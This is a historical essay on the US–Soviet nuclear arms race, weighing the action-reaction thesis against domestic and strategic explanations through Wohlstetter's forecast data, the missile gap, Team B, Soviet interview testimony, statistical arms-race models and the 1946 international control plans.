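Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, found that long-range American forecasts had usually underestimated Soviet missile and bomber numbers. Critics of the build-up had often said the opposite, that the United States exaggerated future Soviet forces and then armed against the exaggeration. Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts from the defense secretaries' annual reports to Congress, starting in 1962, with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. The real number was above the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases, and above the top of the range in 42.

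| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of forecast as share of actual total (average) | Middle of forecast as share of actual increase (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine missile launchers | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | Not given |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | Not given |

The last column is a harder test because it leaves out launchers the forecasters already knew about. Beyond those, the Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBM launchers as the forecasters expected.

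Wohlstetter thought embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials from overestimating Soviet missile forces to underestimating them. Officials also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to destroy American cities. In April 1965 McNamara told an interviewer there was "no indication" that the Soviet Union was seeking a strategic force as large as the American one.

*Foreign Policy* printed several replies with Wohlstetter's follow-up article, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974). Morton Halperin and the arms control advocate Jeremy Stone argued that he had picked the one thing the government underestimated. They said that in the same years it overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the speed at which the Soviet Union would fit them with multiple warheads, Soviet missile defenses and the Chinese missile program, and that these overestimates had served to justify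 the American ABM system and MIRVs.

Nitze's comment in the same issue partly supported them. He recalled an estimate that the Soviet Union would deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. It had deployed fewer than 100. But he thought the estimate had been reasonable at the time, and that the Soviet Union dropped the larger system because American multiple warheads would have overwhelmed it.

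A more serious problem is that Wohlstetter's sample begins in 1962, after the worst overestimates. In 1955 analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), but it never built a fleet of that size. The overestimates behind the missile gap followed. The American stockpile grew fastest in these years, and by the time the forecasts became too low, McNamara was already settling the size of the missile force. Wohlstetter showed that the United States did not always overestimate its rival, but not that the overestimates had little effect in the years of fastest growth. He replied that the missile gap lasted only about three years, and that American analysts had meanwhile underestimated the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as they overestimated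 the ICBMs.

He also denied that an overestimate has to cause a build-up. A 1958 study by the National Planning Association, an American research group, had described a scenario in which the Soviet Union built 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West then built half a million to destroy those. Half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product. Any government would have found better uses for the money long before building that many. A rival that looks too strong to match can also discourage spending, which was part of the reason McNamara had rejected a full defense of American cities.

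### Falling budgets and falling megatonnage

In his follow-up, Wohlstetter asked whether American forces had spiraled upward at all. In constant 1974 dollars, the budget for strategic forces exceeded $19 billion in each of its three highest years between 1956 and 1961. By 1974 it had fallen to $6.77 billion, an average drop of about 8 percent a year since 1961. The combined yield of American strategic weapons had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level.

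Total yield exaggerates the effect of large bombs, which waste much of their energy on the area closest to the explosion. Wohlstetter therefore also used "equivalent megatonnage", which raises each weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds. One eight-megaton bomb counts as 4, while eight one-megaton bombs count as 8. By this measure, the force was nearly twice as destructive at its peak as in 1972.

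Wohlstetter thought people had missed the decline because they noticed new weapons and ignored retirements. In 1956 the Air Force had nearly 1,500 B-47 medium bombers and reconnaissance versions, and by 1974 it had none. The number of air defense aircraft and missiles had fallen by more than six-sevenths since 1959. Submarines and hardened silos had made the remaining weapons harder to destroy, and new locks kept crews from arming some weapons without a release from higher command. Wohlstetter concluded that innovation had made the force cheaper and safer. He said that a contest in which one side added forces while the other cut them was "hardly a race."

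The figures are sound, but they do not measure everything that worried Soviet planners. Spending falls once a government has finished buying a large force, and Wohlstetter acknowledged that the number of American bombers and long-range missiles had stayed roughly level for years. The number of offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–1960 and 1972.

Accuracy had improved even more. In the mid-1950s, American designers expected half of their ICBMs to miss by more than three to five nautical miles. By 1974, Wohlstetter wrote, half the warheads would land within a circle covering only tenths of a square mile. A common measure of a warhead's threat to a silo is its yield to the power of two-thirds, divided by the square of its typical miss distance. Halving the yield cuts the result by 37 percent, but halving the miss distance quadruples it. American forces could therefore lose megatonnage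 and still become more dangerous to Soviet missiles.

### The halt at 1,054 launchers

The United States stopped adding ICBM launchers in 1967, when it had 1,054. Wohlstetter put the Soviet force at roughly 200 ICBMs in 1964–1965. According to an official American count, it rose from 340 launchers to 720 in the year to October 1967. The Soviet force passed the American total by about 1970 and kept growing.

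People who reject the action-reaction thesis see McNamara's decision to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles as the clearest case of restraint that the other side did not return. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, told Trachtenberg and colleagues that the decision had "helped to fuel the Soviet buildup" because it gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets. Brown told a congressional committee in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build", which is the best-known summary of this view.

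Some of the Soviet growth after 1967 reflected earlier decisions, but according to Wohlstetter, the Soviet Union usually finished a launcher about a year and a half after starting work on it. If Soviet leaders had decided in 1967 to match the American halt, the effect should have been visible by about 1969. But they had little reason to stop while they were still behind, so the growth beyond 1,054 launchers is stronger evidence for Nitze's side than the growth up to that number.

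It is also unclear how much American restraint there was for the Soviet Union to reciprocate. From 1970, multiple warheads roughly doubled the number of weapons on the same American launchers, and the increase at sea was larger. A Soviet planner counting warheads would have seen a rapid American build-up. Wohlstetter thought warheads were a poor measure because the largest American offensive warhead had about a thousand times the yield of the smallest. This is a fair objection to counting only warheads, but it applies at least as strongly to counting launchers, which might carry one warhead or ten.

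Brown was talking about spending, and in his annual report that year he made the point about whole defense budgets. American defense budgets fell in the early 1970s largely because the Vietnam War was ending, which gave Moscow no particular reason to build fewer missiles. Brown also served a president who signed a second SALT treaty in 1979, so he evidently did not think the continuing Soviet build-up made agreements useless.

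Trachtenberg and colleagues go further than Brown. They accept that each side paid attention to the other's weapons, but say they found no evidence that American restraint led to restraint elsewhere. Their study covers major changes in American policy from the late 1960s on, so it leaves out the years when the American arsenal grew fastest. It relies partly on interviews with former American officials, several of whom had worked on the programs it discusses. Their conclusion is too sweeping even for the period the study covers. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most American short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar steps within days.

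The study also quotes a 1981 Pentagon history of the strategic competition by Ernest May and three co-authors, who found that the evidence did not fit a simple action-reaction cycle. In the same passage, they rejected generalizations about "inexorable Soviet designs", which is just as much a problem for Nitze's view.

### What restraint might have cost

Even if the Soviet Union armed regardless of what the United States did, defenders of the build-up must also show that the United States needed more than a secure ability to retaliate. Nitze thought it did. He called it "suicidal" to attack Soviet cities if deterrence failed, in a passage that Jasen Castillo quotes in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on a book about the nuclear competition. Nitze wanted enough weapons aimed at Soviet forces to convince Moscow that it could not win. He also believed that nuclear superiority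 would help the United States in disputes short of war.

The columnist Joseph Alsop, who said he had coined the phrase "missile gap", compared weapons to fire insurance. In his reply to Wohlstetter, he wrote that people insure their houses against a very small risk, so a country should pay to avoid even a 5 percent chance of destruction. By his count, about 30 percent of intelligence officers still feared a missile gap in October 1960, so he accused Eisenhower of accepting a 30 percent chance of national destruction. But the share of officers who feared a gap does not measure the probability of destruction. Unlike fire insurance, extra missiles may also increase the risk they are meant to guard against, by making a frightened rival more likely to strike first.

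The case for more weapons is stronger for allies. West European governments had to believe that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a new missile aimed mainly at Europe. According to Castillo, Carter's officials at first thought NATO had enough weapons to offset it, but West Germany and other allies persuaded them that NATO needed to respond. The United States sent Pershing II and cruise missiles, and the 1987 treaty then abolished such missiles on both sides. Trachtenberg and colleagues credit the American deployment with making the treaty possible. It gave the United States something to trade, although the Soviet Union had also changed leaders by then.

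Paul Warnke argued that a lead in nuclear weapons was not worth having. In "Apes on a Treadmill" (1975), he compared the United States and the Soviet Union to apes that copied each other and got nowhere. He proposed that Washington suspend many of its new programs and show further restraint if Moscow responded by freezing its own build-up. His grandson of the same name notes in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019) that the elder Warnke did not dispute Wohlstetter's figures. If a lead had no military or political use, it hardly mattered that Soviet forces were growing faster. Washington never tried his proposal on the scale he intended, and the halt at 1,054 launchers was a poor substitute because American warheads kept multiplying.

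### Competing on purpose

More recent historians have used declassified records to argue that American leaders of the 1970s had a competitive strategy. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Green examines why the United States kept improving its nuclear forces after both sides could retaliate, and concludes that the competition continued "because American leaders chose it." Scholars who think mutual assured destruction should have ended the race usually blame Congress, industry and the armed services instead.

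A contribution to Mahnken's roundtable summarizes the reasons given by supporters of this view. It was not always clear which side was defending the status quo, as in Berlin, so each might expect the other to back down in a crisis. New technology might also make retaliatory forces vulnerable. American methods of finding Soviet submarines, for example, worked much better than the public knew. A government that wrongly believed it could win a nuclear war might also take greater risks, so Washington had reason to care what Moscow believed. In 1975, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets probably expected their shelters to preserve a core of political and economic leaders.

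American leaders doubted that Congress would pay for as many missiles as the Soviet Union could build, but they were confident in American technology. They therefore sought to limit the size of the arsenals while keeping their freedom to improve accuracy and to build multiple warheads and cruise missiles. Maurer makes a similar argument about the SALT talks in *Competitive Arms Control*. NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* summarizes the advice he has since drawn from that argument, which is that Washington should leave weapons unlimited where it has a decisive lead, seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, and let rivals lead where it does not want to compete.

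Maurer's most detailed example is the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, wanted to exploit an American lead in electronics and computing. In 1969 they proposed a missile defense system called Safeguard, with a dozen sites. The Senate approved its first stage only after the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard then supported a strict treaty, because it would limit the Soviet Union to about what Congress would fund. When the Senate seemed more willing to pay to defend missile silos, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one.

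The final treaty allowed each side two missile defense sites, but the Pentagon kept the right to do research and limited testing, and to withdraw. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported the same treaty because they thought missile defenses were dangerous. Kissinger wanted some of what each camp wanted. In May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best." According to an insider's account in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, the Pentagon was at first wary of the talks but came to support them as a way to offset cuts by Congress.

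Some officials almost certainly saw arms control as a way to compete. It is less clear that they had a plan, since the Pentagon changed its demands whenever the mood in Congress changed. It is also unclear who benefited. Gray thought the treaty was a Soviet success, because it stopped a contest in which the Soviet Union was close to a decade behind. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* concludes that the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles "spurred the arms race".

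Green admits that his theory only partly explains McNamara's policy, so the halt of 1967, which Nitze's side cites as failed restraint, fits poorly into a history of deliberate competition. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, argues that Green attacks a "straw-man version" of the theory he rejects. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that civilian leaders had as much control as Green suggests. In the 1980s, officials discovered that military planners had defined "city" so narrowly that a strike meant to spare Soviet cities would have destroyed them all. Green replies that this supports his view, since civilians wanted flexible options for fighting a nuclear war and the military resisted.

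Green and Maurer defend American policy as purposeful, but they give up the part of the older defense that held Washington was simply answering Soviet moves. If Washington deliberately pushed ahead where it had a technical lead, York had reason to say that the United States often set the pace. Green believes the effort reassured allies, diverted Soviet resources, and brought the United States close to escaping mutual vulnerability, though it never did. Sagan would judge the policy by whether threatening Soviet forces made a nuclear war by mistake more likely.

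## Did the two sides really respond to each other?

The three explanations predict different patterns. If each side mainly responded to the other, its forces should grow some years after its rival's did and level off when its rival's leveled off. If domestic pressure drove the race, weapons production should follow budgets, elections and factory schedules, whatever the rival was doing. Those who see American policy as a sound response to a hostile power expect the record to show that Washington responded to Moscow but Moscow kept building when Washington stopped.

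Each government could respond only to what it believed about the other, and both were often badly wrong. The best-known example is the missile gap.

### The missile gap

On November 12, 1957, less than six weeks after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961. That month a panel of outside experts sent Eisenhower the Gaither report, which warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The report proposed raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country, but Eisenhower adopted little of it.

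The figure of 500 had almost no evidence behind it. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces it to an earlier mistake. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers flying over Moscow. Air Force analysts assumed the factory had built about twice that many and projected a fleet of 500 or more. CIA economists then studied the numbers painted on the bombers' tails and found that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. By the time the economists won the argument, Sputnik was in orbit. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence then changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

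Analysts also worked backward from American targets. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, from the Eisenhower years, conceded that Soviet strategic ideas did not show how large the missile force would be. The analysts therefore calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to severely damage American bomber bases and related installations. By this method, the more bases the United States had, the more missiles it would expect the Soviet Union to want.

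By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecasts, though not nearly enough. The actual numbers below come from CIA analysis done years later.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Some evidence at the time cast doubt on the existence of a large Soviet missile force. A panel advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but had seen only 15 by late August. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on Soviet missile production, estimated that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find such a workforce. But American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so hidden missiles could not be ruled out. Intelligence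 officers at the Strategic Air Command argued that the Soviets were concealing missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Khrushchev's boasts about mass production encouraged such fears, and a CIA paper of June 1959 treated the boasts as fact.

Each armed service's estimate also matched its budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted thousands of missiles, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest and came closest to the truth. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviets had carried out more tests than the six the CIA had counted. CIA investigators found nothing to support this and suspected that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. The missile gap is therefore also evidence for the domestic explanation, since people who stood to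 gain from a strong enemy helped to create the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead.

Satellites settled the matter. The first successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights over the country. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites a memoir by the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg for the claim that the 1961 estimate was exactly four, against about forty American ICBMs.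 The true number was four, but American intelligence did not know that yet.

### The American missiles came anyway

The correction did not stop the American build-up. In a draft memorandum that same month, September 1961, McNamara proposed a force of 1,887 long-range missiles for 1967. Kennedy's campaign had made a small force politically awkward, but there was also a strategic argument for a large one. McNamara had to plan for what the Soviet Union might have in six years, so planners could accept that the current Soviet force was smaller than they had thought and still prepare for a large one. According to the new estimate, Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963.

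It is hard to say how many American missiles were built because of the missile gap. Work on Atlas had begun well before Sputnik, and Eisenhower resisted the panic. He had an aide find out why the Soviet bombers forecast earlier had not appeared, and the answer made him skeptical of the missile forecasts too. But Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with new or faster funding for about a dozen American strategic weapons programs at once. The scare probably affected the speed and size of the American missile buildup more than the decision to begin it.

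### Minuteman, Cuba and the Soviet build-up

By the end of 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles, and it began to catch up. According to the action-reaction thesis, the obvious cause is that the United States had built up its missiles to counter a Soviet lead that did not exist, which left the Soviets needing more of their own. Many accounts instead emphasize the humiliation of October 1962, when Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly warned an American negotiator soon afterward that the United States would never be able to do this again.

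Neither cause explains the start of the build-up. A 1963 American estimate, published by the State Department, identified 18 Soviet ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers finished or under construction. The Soviet Union had begun all 18 before December 1961, ten months before the Cuban crisis and almost a year before the first Minuteman went on alert. Soviet leaders had evidently decided to build a substantial force as soon as they had a more practical missile than the huge rocket that launched Sputnik. American plans may have influenced that decision, but they cannot have been the only reason, since any country with a working ICBM and an enemy overseas would want to deploy some.

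The much larger Soviet expansion after 1964 is more likely to have been a reaction. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who later became chief of the General Staff, told interviewers that the Soviet Union could not have answered an American attack with a massive strike of its own in 1962 and gained that ability only in the late 1960s. Andrian Danilevich, a general who spent 26 years on the General Staff, said that fear of falling behind had spurred the rapid development of Soviet ICBMs. The inability to retaliate on a massive scale would have given the Soviet government good reason to build several hundred more missiles even if Khrushchev had never sent any to Cuba.

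The Cuban crisis and the American lead are also hard to separate as causes. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, recalled that the Soviet Union had about 40 missiles in Cuba when very few at home could reach the United States. It sent them at least partly to make up for that shortage, and withdrawing them exposed the shortage to the world. The crisis probably made the Soviet expansion more urgent and discredited bluffing as a substitute for missiles, while the American lead explains why Soviet leaders thought they needed so many. Neither cause explains why the Soviet Union went past the American total of 1,054 ICBM launchers after about 1970. A country that wanted only to avoid another Cuba could have stopped near that number.

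### Testimony from the losing side

The best evidence of what Soviet planners thought they were doing comes from the interviews for the BDM study. Hines, a former American army officer and government analyst, and two colleagues questioned Soviet officials from about 1989 to 1994. The volume of testimony covers 22 people from the Soviet side, including generals, missile testers, the head of a missile research institute and Communist Party officials who oversaw the arms industry. It also includes seven American officials, two of them former defense secretaries.

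Hines turned to interviews because Soviet military archives after 1963 were practically closed. He tried to ask everyone the same questions, see people alone and return to the best-informed witnesses over several years, but conditions often fell short of this. Hines and colleagues explain that many of the men disliked tape recorders, so some records are notes, or summaries that an interviewer wrote from memory. Korobushin gave his interview in the office of Kataev, the former party adviser, who joined in.

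The witnesses' memories were another problem. Kataev listed the American MX missile among the threats of the mid-1960s. When Hines objected that the program began in the 1970s, Kataev insisted that Soviet intelligence had reported the name possibly as early as 1963. The witnesses also contradicted one another about the early 1980s. Akhromeev denied that anyone had thought war imminent, but Gelii Batenin, a general who had worked for him, could not recall a tenser time since 1962, and Kataev remembered party officials keeping a night watch.

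On the main question, though, nearly all the witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. They pointed to accurate American missiles with multiple warheads, to Washington's refusal to promise that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and later to the Pershing II missiles in West Germany. They also thought American silos looked weakly protected and stood close together, and reasoned that missiles unable to survive an attack must be meant for a first strike. The German surprise attack of June 1941 influenced all their planning.

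This is good evidence of fear, but it's less clear how many weapons were built because of that fear. Mozzhorin, the head of the missile research institute, said that by the late 1960s the Soviet Union had so many ICBMs that it no longer expected an American attack. The force kept growing for years after that.

The same witnesses admitted that the Soviet Union had wanted superiority. Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst, said that the leadership set out to get it once the two sides were roughly equal in the early 1970s, and that parity became official policy only after 1985. Danilevich said his country had sought superiority "just as the U.S." did. Soviet planners thought the balance was always shifting, so a side that stopped trying to get ahead would soon fall behind, and they felt secure only with the balance in their own favor. They calculated that better accuracy and other improvements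 had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

Such a belief makes it hard to tell defense from ambition. A planner who expects his rival to pull ahead will build even if the rival has paused, and he can sincerely call this a reaction. Hines concludes that if the United States had cut back its modernization, the Soviet Union would probably have continued its own in the hope of gaining the lead. This conclusion seriously weakens the case that American restraint would have brought a prompt Soviet response.

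The clearest Soviet reactions were to particular technologies, including multiple warheads and cruise missiles. Some of these responses were based on mistaken beliefs, as the American response to the supposed missile gap had been. The Soviet Union built its own space shuttle, Buran, over the Defense Ministry's objections because officials wrongly believed the American shuttle was a military system. Domestic politics could also block a sensible reaction. In the early 1960s, one design bureau proposed responding to improving American accuracy with mobile missiles, which would be harder to hit. The science committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces supported the idea, but Defense Minister Grechko stopped work on a rail-based missile and disbanded the committee.

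### Team B

American analysts had argued since the 1960s about whether the Soviet Union wanted equality or superiority. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, let a panel of outside experts examine the same evidence as the CIA and write a competing report. Richard Pipes led the panel, known as Team B, whose members had a reputation for taking a darker view of the Soviet threat than most government analysts. They complained that before 1974 the official estimates had never seriously considered that Moscow might be seeking superiority. They believed Moscow wanted as large a lead as it could get and regarded nuclear weapons as tools of coercion.

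The BDM interviews support part of this. Soviet leaders wanted superiority and never accepted mutual vulnerability as a stable arrangement. Analysts who said otherwise had underestimated Soviet ambition. But by 1976 the official estimate also raised the possibility that Moscow was seeking superiority, so the dispute was partly about emphasis.

Team B's claim that Soviet leaders were ready to use nuclear weapons for gain has held up much worse. According to the interviews, these leaders doubted that their country could survive a nuclear war. Hines found that American analysts overestimated Soviet aggressiveness more often than they underestimated it, partly because they inferred intentions from weapons, assuming that the Soviet military had asked for everything the factories made. Soviet officers had inferred American intentions from American silos in a similar way.

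In the late 1970s many American officials feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which new Soviet ICBMs would be accurate enough to destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. Podvig (2008) checked this fear against Soviet documents in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. He found that American intelligence had substantially overestimated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos, and that the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike.

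An error in accuracy matters a great deal in such calculations. Suppose analysts credit one warhead with a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. By the standard formula, if its typical miss distance is really twice what they think, the chance falls to about 44 percent. An attack with one such warhead on each of 1,000 silos would then leave about 560 missiles, when the analysts expected 100. (The figures are hypothetical, and an attacker might use two warheads per silo.)

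Podvig goes further and argues that the Soviet Union never tried to acquire a first-strike capability and concentrated on retaliation. This fits the decisions of the 1970s better than those of the 1960s, when Grechko hoped to strike American missiles before they could be launched. Podvig's evidence is strongest on what the Soviet force could do, and a country could want to strike first in an emergency without building a force that could do so successfully.

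His work strengthens the case that each side reacted to a distorted picture of the other. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* attributes much of the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s to the sense of vulnerability that new Soviet missiles created. Unlike those feared in 1957, these missiles were real, and the number of Soviet warheads was rising fast, but the United States misjudged what the missiles could do.

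The evidence on the Soviet side points more toward domestic causes. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) quotes Podvig's conclusion that the Soviet build-up was "driven primarily by the inertia of the military industrial complex". Podvig based this on documents rather than the memories of retired officers, who had reasons to blame others. The same article calls Team B an "unmitigated disaster" and wrong in nearly every way. That is too harsh, given what Soviet officials later said about superiority, but it fairly describes the panel's fears about a first strike.

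### Looking for reactions in the numbers

Richardson's equations predict that each country's arms will depend on the other's, so statistics ought to help show whether the two sides responded to each other. A crude test uses the American and estimated Soviet stockpiles at five-year intervals from 1945 to 1990, giving nine changes for each country. The table compares each American change with the Soviet change in the same period or a later one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the American and Soviet changes had a perfect positive linear relationship, 0 that they had no linear relationship, and −1 that they had a perfect negative one.

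| Delay before the Soviet change | Pairs compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | −0.25 |
| 5 years | 8 | −0.06 |
| 10 years | 7 | 0.14 |
| 15 years | 6 | 0.31 |

With so few pairs, chance could easily produce any of these results. A researcher could also choose the fifteen-year delay to show a Soviet reaction, or the five-year delay to show none. In the reverse test, the American stockpile tended to shrink in the five years after the Soviet one grew, with a correlation of −0.67. That does not mean the Soviet buildup caused the American cuts, since the United States had built its arsenal first and was retiring old weapons while the Soviet Union caught up.

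In "Arms Race Modeling" (1981), the political scientists Stephen Majeski and David Jones applied a better method to annual military spending. They tested whether one country's past spending improved a forecast of its rival's spending that already included the rival's own past spending, which economists call a test of Granger causality. For the United States and the Soviet Union, one side's past spending did little to improve the forecast of the other's.

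John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in "Sophisticated Reaction in the U.S.-Soviet Arms Race" (1988) that a competent government forecasts its rival's spending from everything it knows and adjusts at once, so a delayed reaction may never appear in the data. Only surprises would then change the two budgets, and they would change both at about the same time. Williams and McGinnis found the American and Soviet figures consistent with this model. But a common shock, such as a crisis in a third country, could produce much the same pattern.

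Poor data weaken all these tests. The Soviet government published a defense budget that nobody in the West believed, so researchers had to use American estimates. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defense, mostly because it had misjudged Soviet costs, although Soviet forces were no larger than before. Total spending also combines missiles with soldiers' pay and, for the United States, the cost of the Vietnam War. Response times are unlikely to be constant in any case, because a government can change its alert plans in months but may need ten years to design and deploy a new missile.

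The missile gap shows a deeper problem with testing whether each side responded to the other's actual forces. In a statistical model that counted the four ICBM launchers the Soviets had in mid-1961, the American program would look unprovoked, but American planners had been working from forecasts of 140 to 200. A fair test would need to use each government's forecasts of its rival's forces several years ahead, and most of the Soviet forecasts are still in closed archives or lost.

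### Forecasts, delays and momentum

The weak statistical results therefore neither refute nor support the action-reaction thesis. The case for it rests on decisions that historians can trace. American officials sped up missile programs because they believed in a Soviet lead that did not exist, and Soviet designers copied one American technology after another. In Richardson's terms, each country's arsenal grew according to its forecast of the other's arms, plus a large term for domestic pressure.

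That extra term was bigger on the Soviet side, at least under Brezhnev, when factories turned out missiles that nobody had ordered. In the United States it showed up more in the forecasts, since the service that wanted the most missiles also predicted the most enemy missiles. Americans were sometimes right about the direction of events. In 1961 McNamara planned against several hundred Soviet ICBMs, and the Soviet Union had them by 1967, though his own program was probably one of the reasons.

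These delays and pressures would have made restraint slow to work. The other side would have had to notice that its rival had stopped, believe that the pause would last, and overrule the people whose jobs depended on building more missiles. The United States knew within about a year of its first successful spy satellite that the missile gap was false, but it kept building ICBMs until 1967.

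## Could the hydrogen bomb have been prevented? 1945 to 1952

Nobody can rerun history to see whether an untried bargain would have worked, so it is easy to call something a missed chance. The claim should pass four tests:

1. Leaders had a concrete option within their reach.
2. The two sides could have verified it with the means of the day.
3. The rival would probably have accepted it and kept to it.
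4. It would have changed what followed.

The best candidates for an early missed chance at restraint are the 1945 and 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy, and the 1949 to 1952 proposals to stop the hydrogen bomb before anyone had tested one. Arsenals were still small, so an agreement then would have required much less disarmament than any later one.

### Warnings before Hiroshima

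In 1944, before the atomic bomb was finished, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, were already worried about an arms race with the Soviet Union. They hoped the prospect of a hydrogen bomb would persuade President Franklin Roosevelt to consider international control. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also wanted to approach Moscow during the war. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Roosevelt and his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, instead kept the bomb secret and saved it for possible use in later diplomacy.

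In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a warning now known as the Franck report. They thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.) They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any control agreement needed, so they proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They also admitted that promises on paper would not be enough, and suggested rationing uranium or tracking every pound mined.

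At that point there was far less of a Soviet program to stop. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian estimates that it had about a thousand people or fewer in early 1945. That May its leaders asked for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. After Hiroshima Stalin turned it into a crash program, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction. Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, so he would have learned little from an approach before Hiroshima. It might have shown him that Washington did not mean to shut him out, though he might not have believed it.

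### The plan of 1946 and what Baruch changed

The first detailed American plan appeared in March 1946, from a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote it. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* credits the basic idea to the physicists Oppenheimer and Isidor Rabi.

The consultants did not think inspection alone would work. If every country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to determine which ones secretly served a bomb program. They therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material, leaving safer work such as research to individual countries. Any government that opened such a plant of its own would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed, so violations would be easy to recognize. The authority would also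 spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. Acheson and Lilienthal thought this was a mistake. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to rearm or fight, whatever the voting rules were, and the demand gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. The timing was also a problem, because the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory much earlier.

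Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months, and each government would then pass laws to punish violations. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, and the proposal gave outsiders no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspection of plants, which fell well short of the international ownership in the American plan.

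Baruch's changes made the offer harder to accept, but they probably did not decide the outcome. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books judges that Stalin would have rejected the plan even without the change to the veto. He suspected the Americans of trying to make their monopoly permanent. According to Holloway, Stalin did not expect a war soon, but he feared the United States would use the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement. An inspection system would not have removed that fear.

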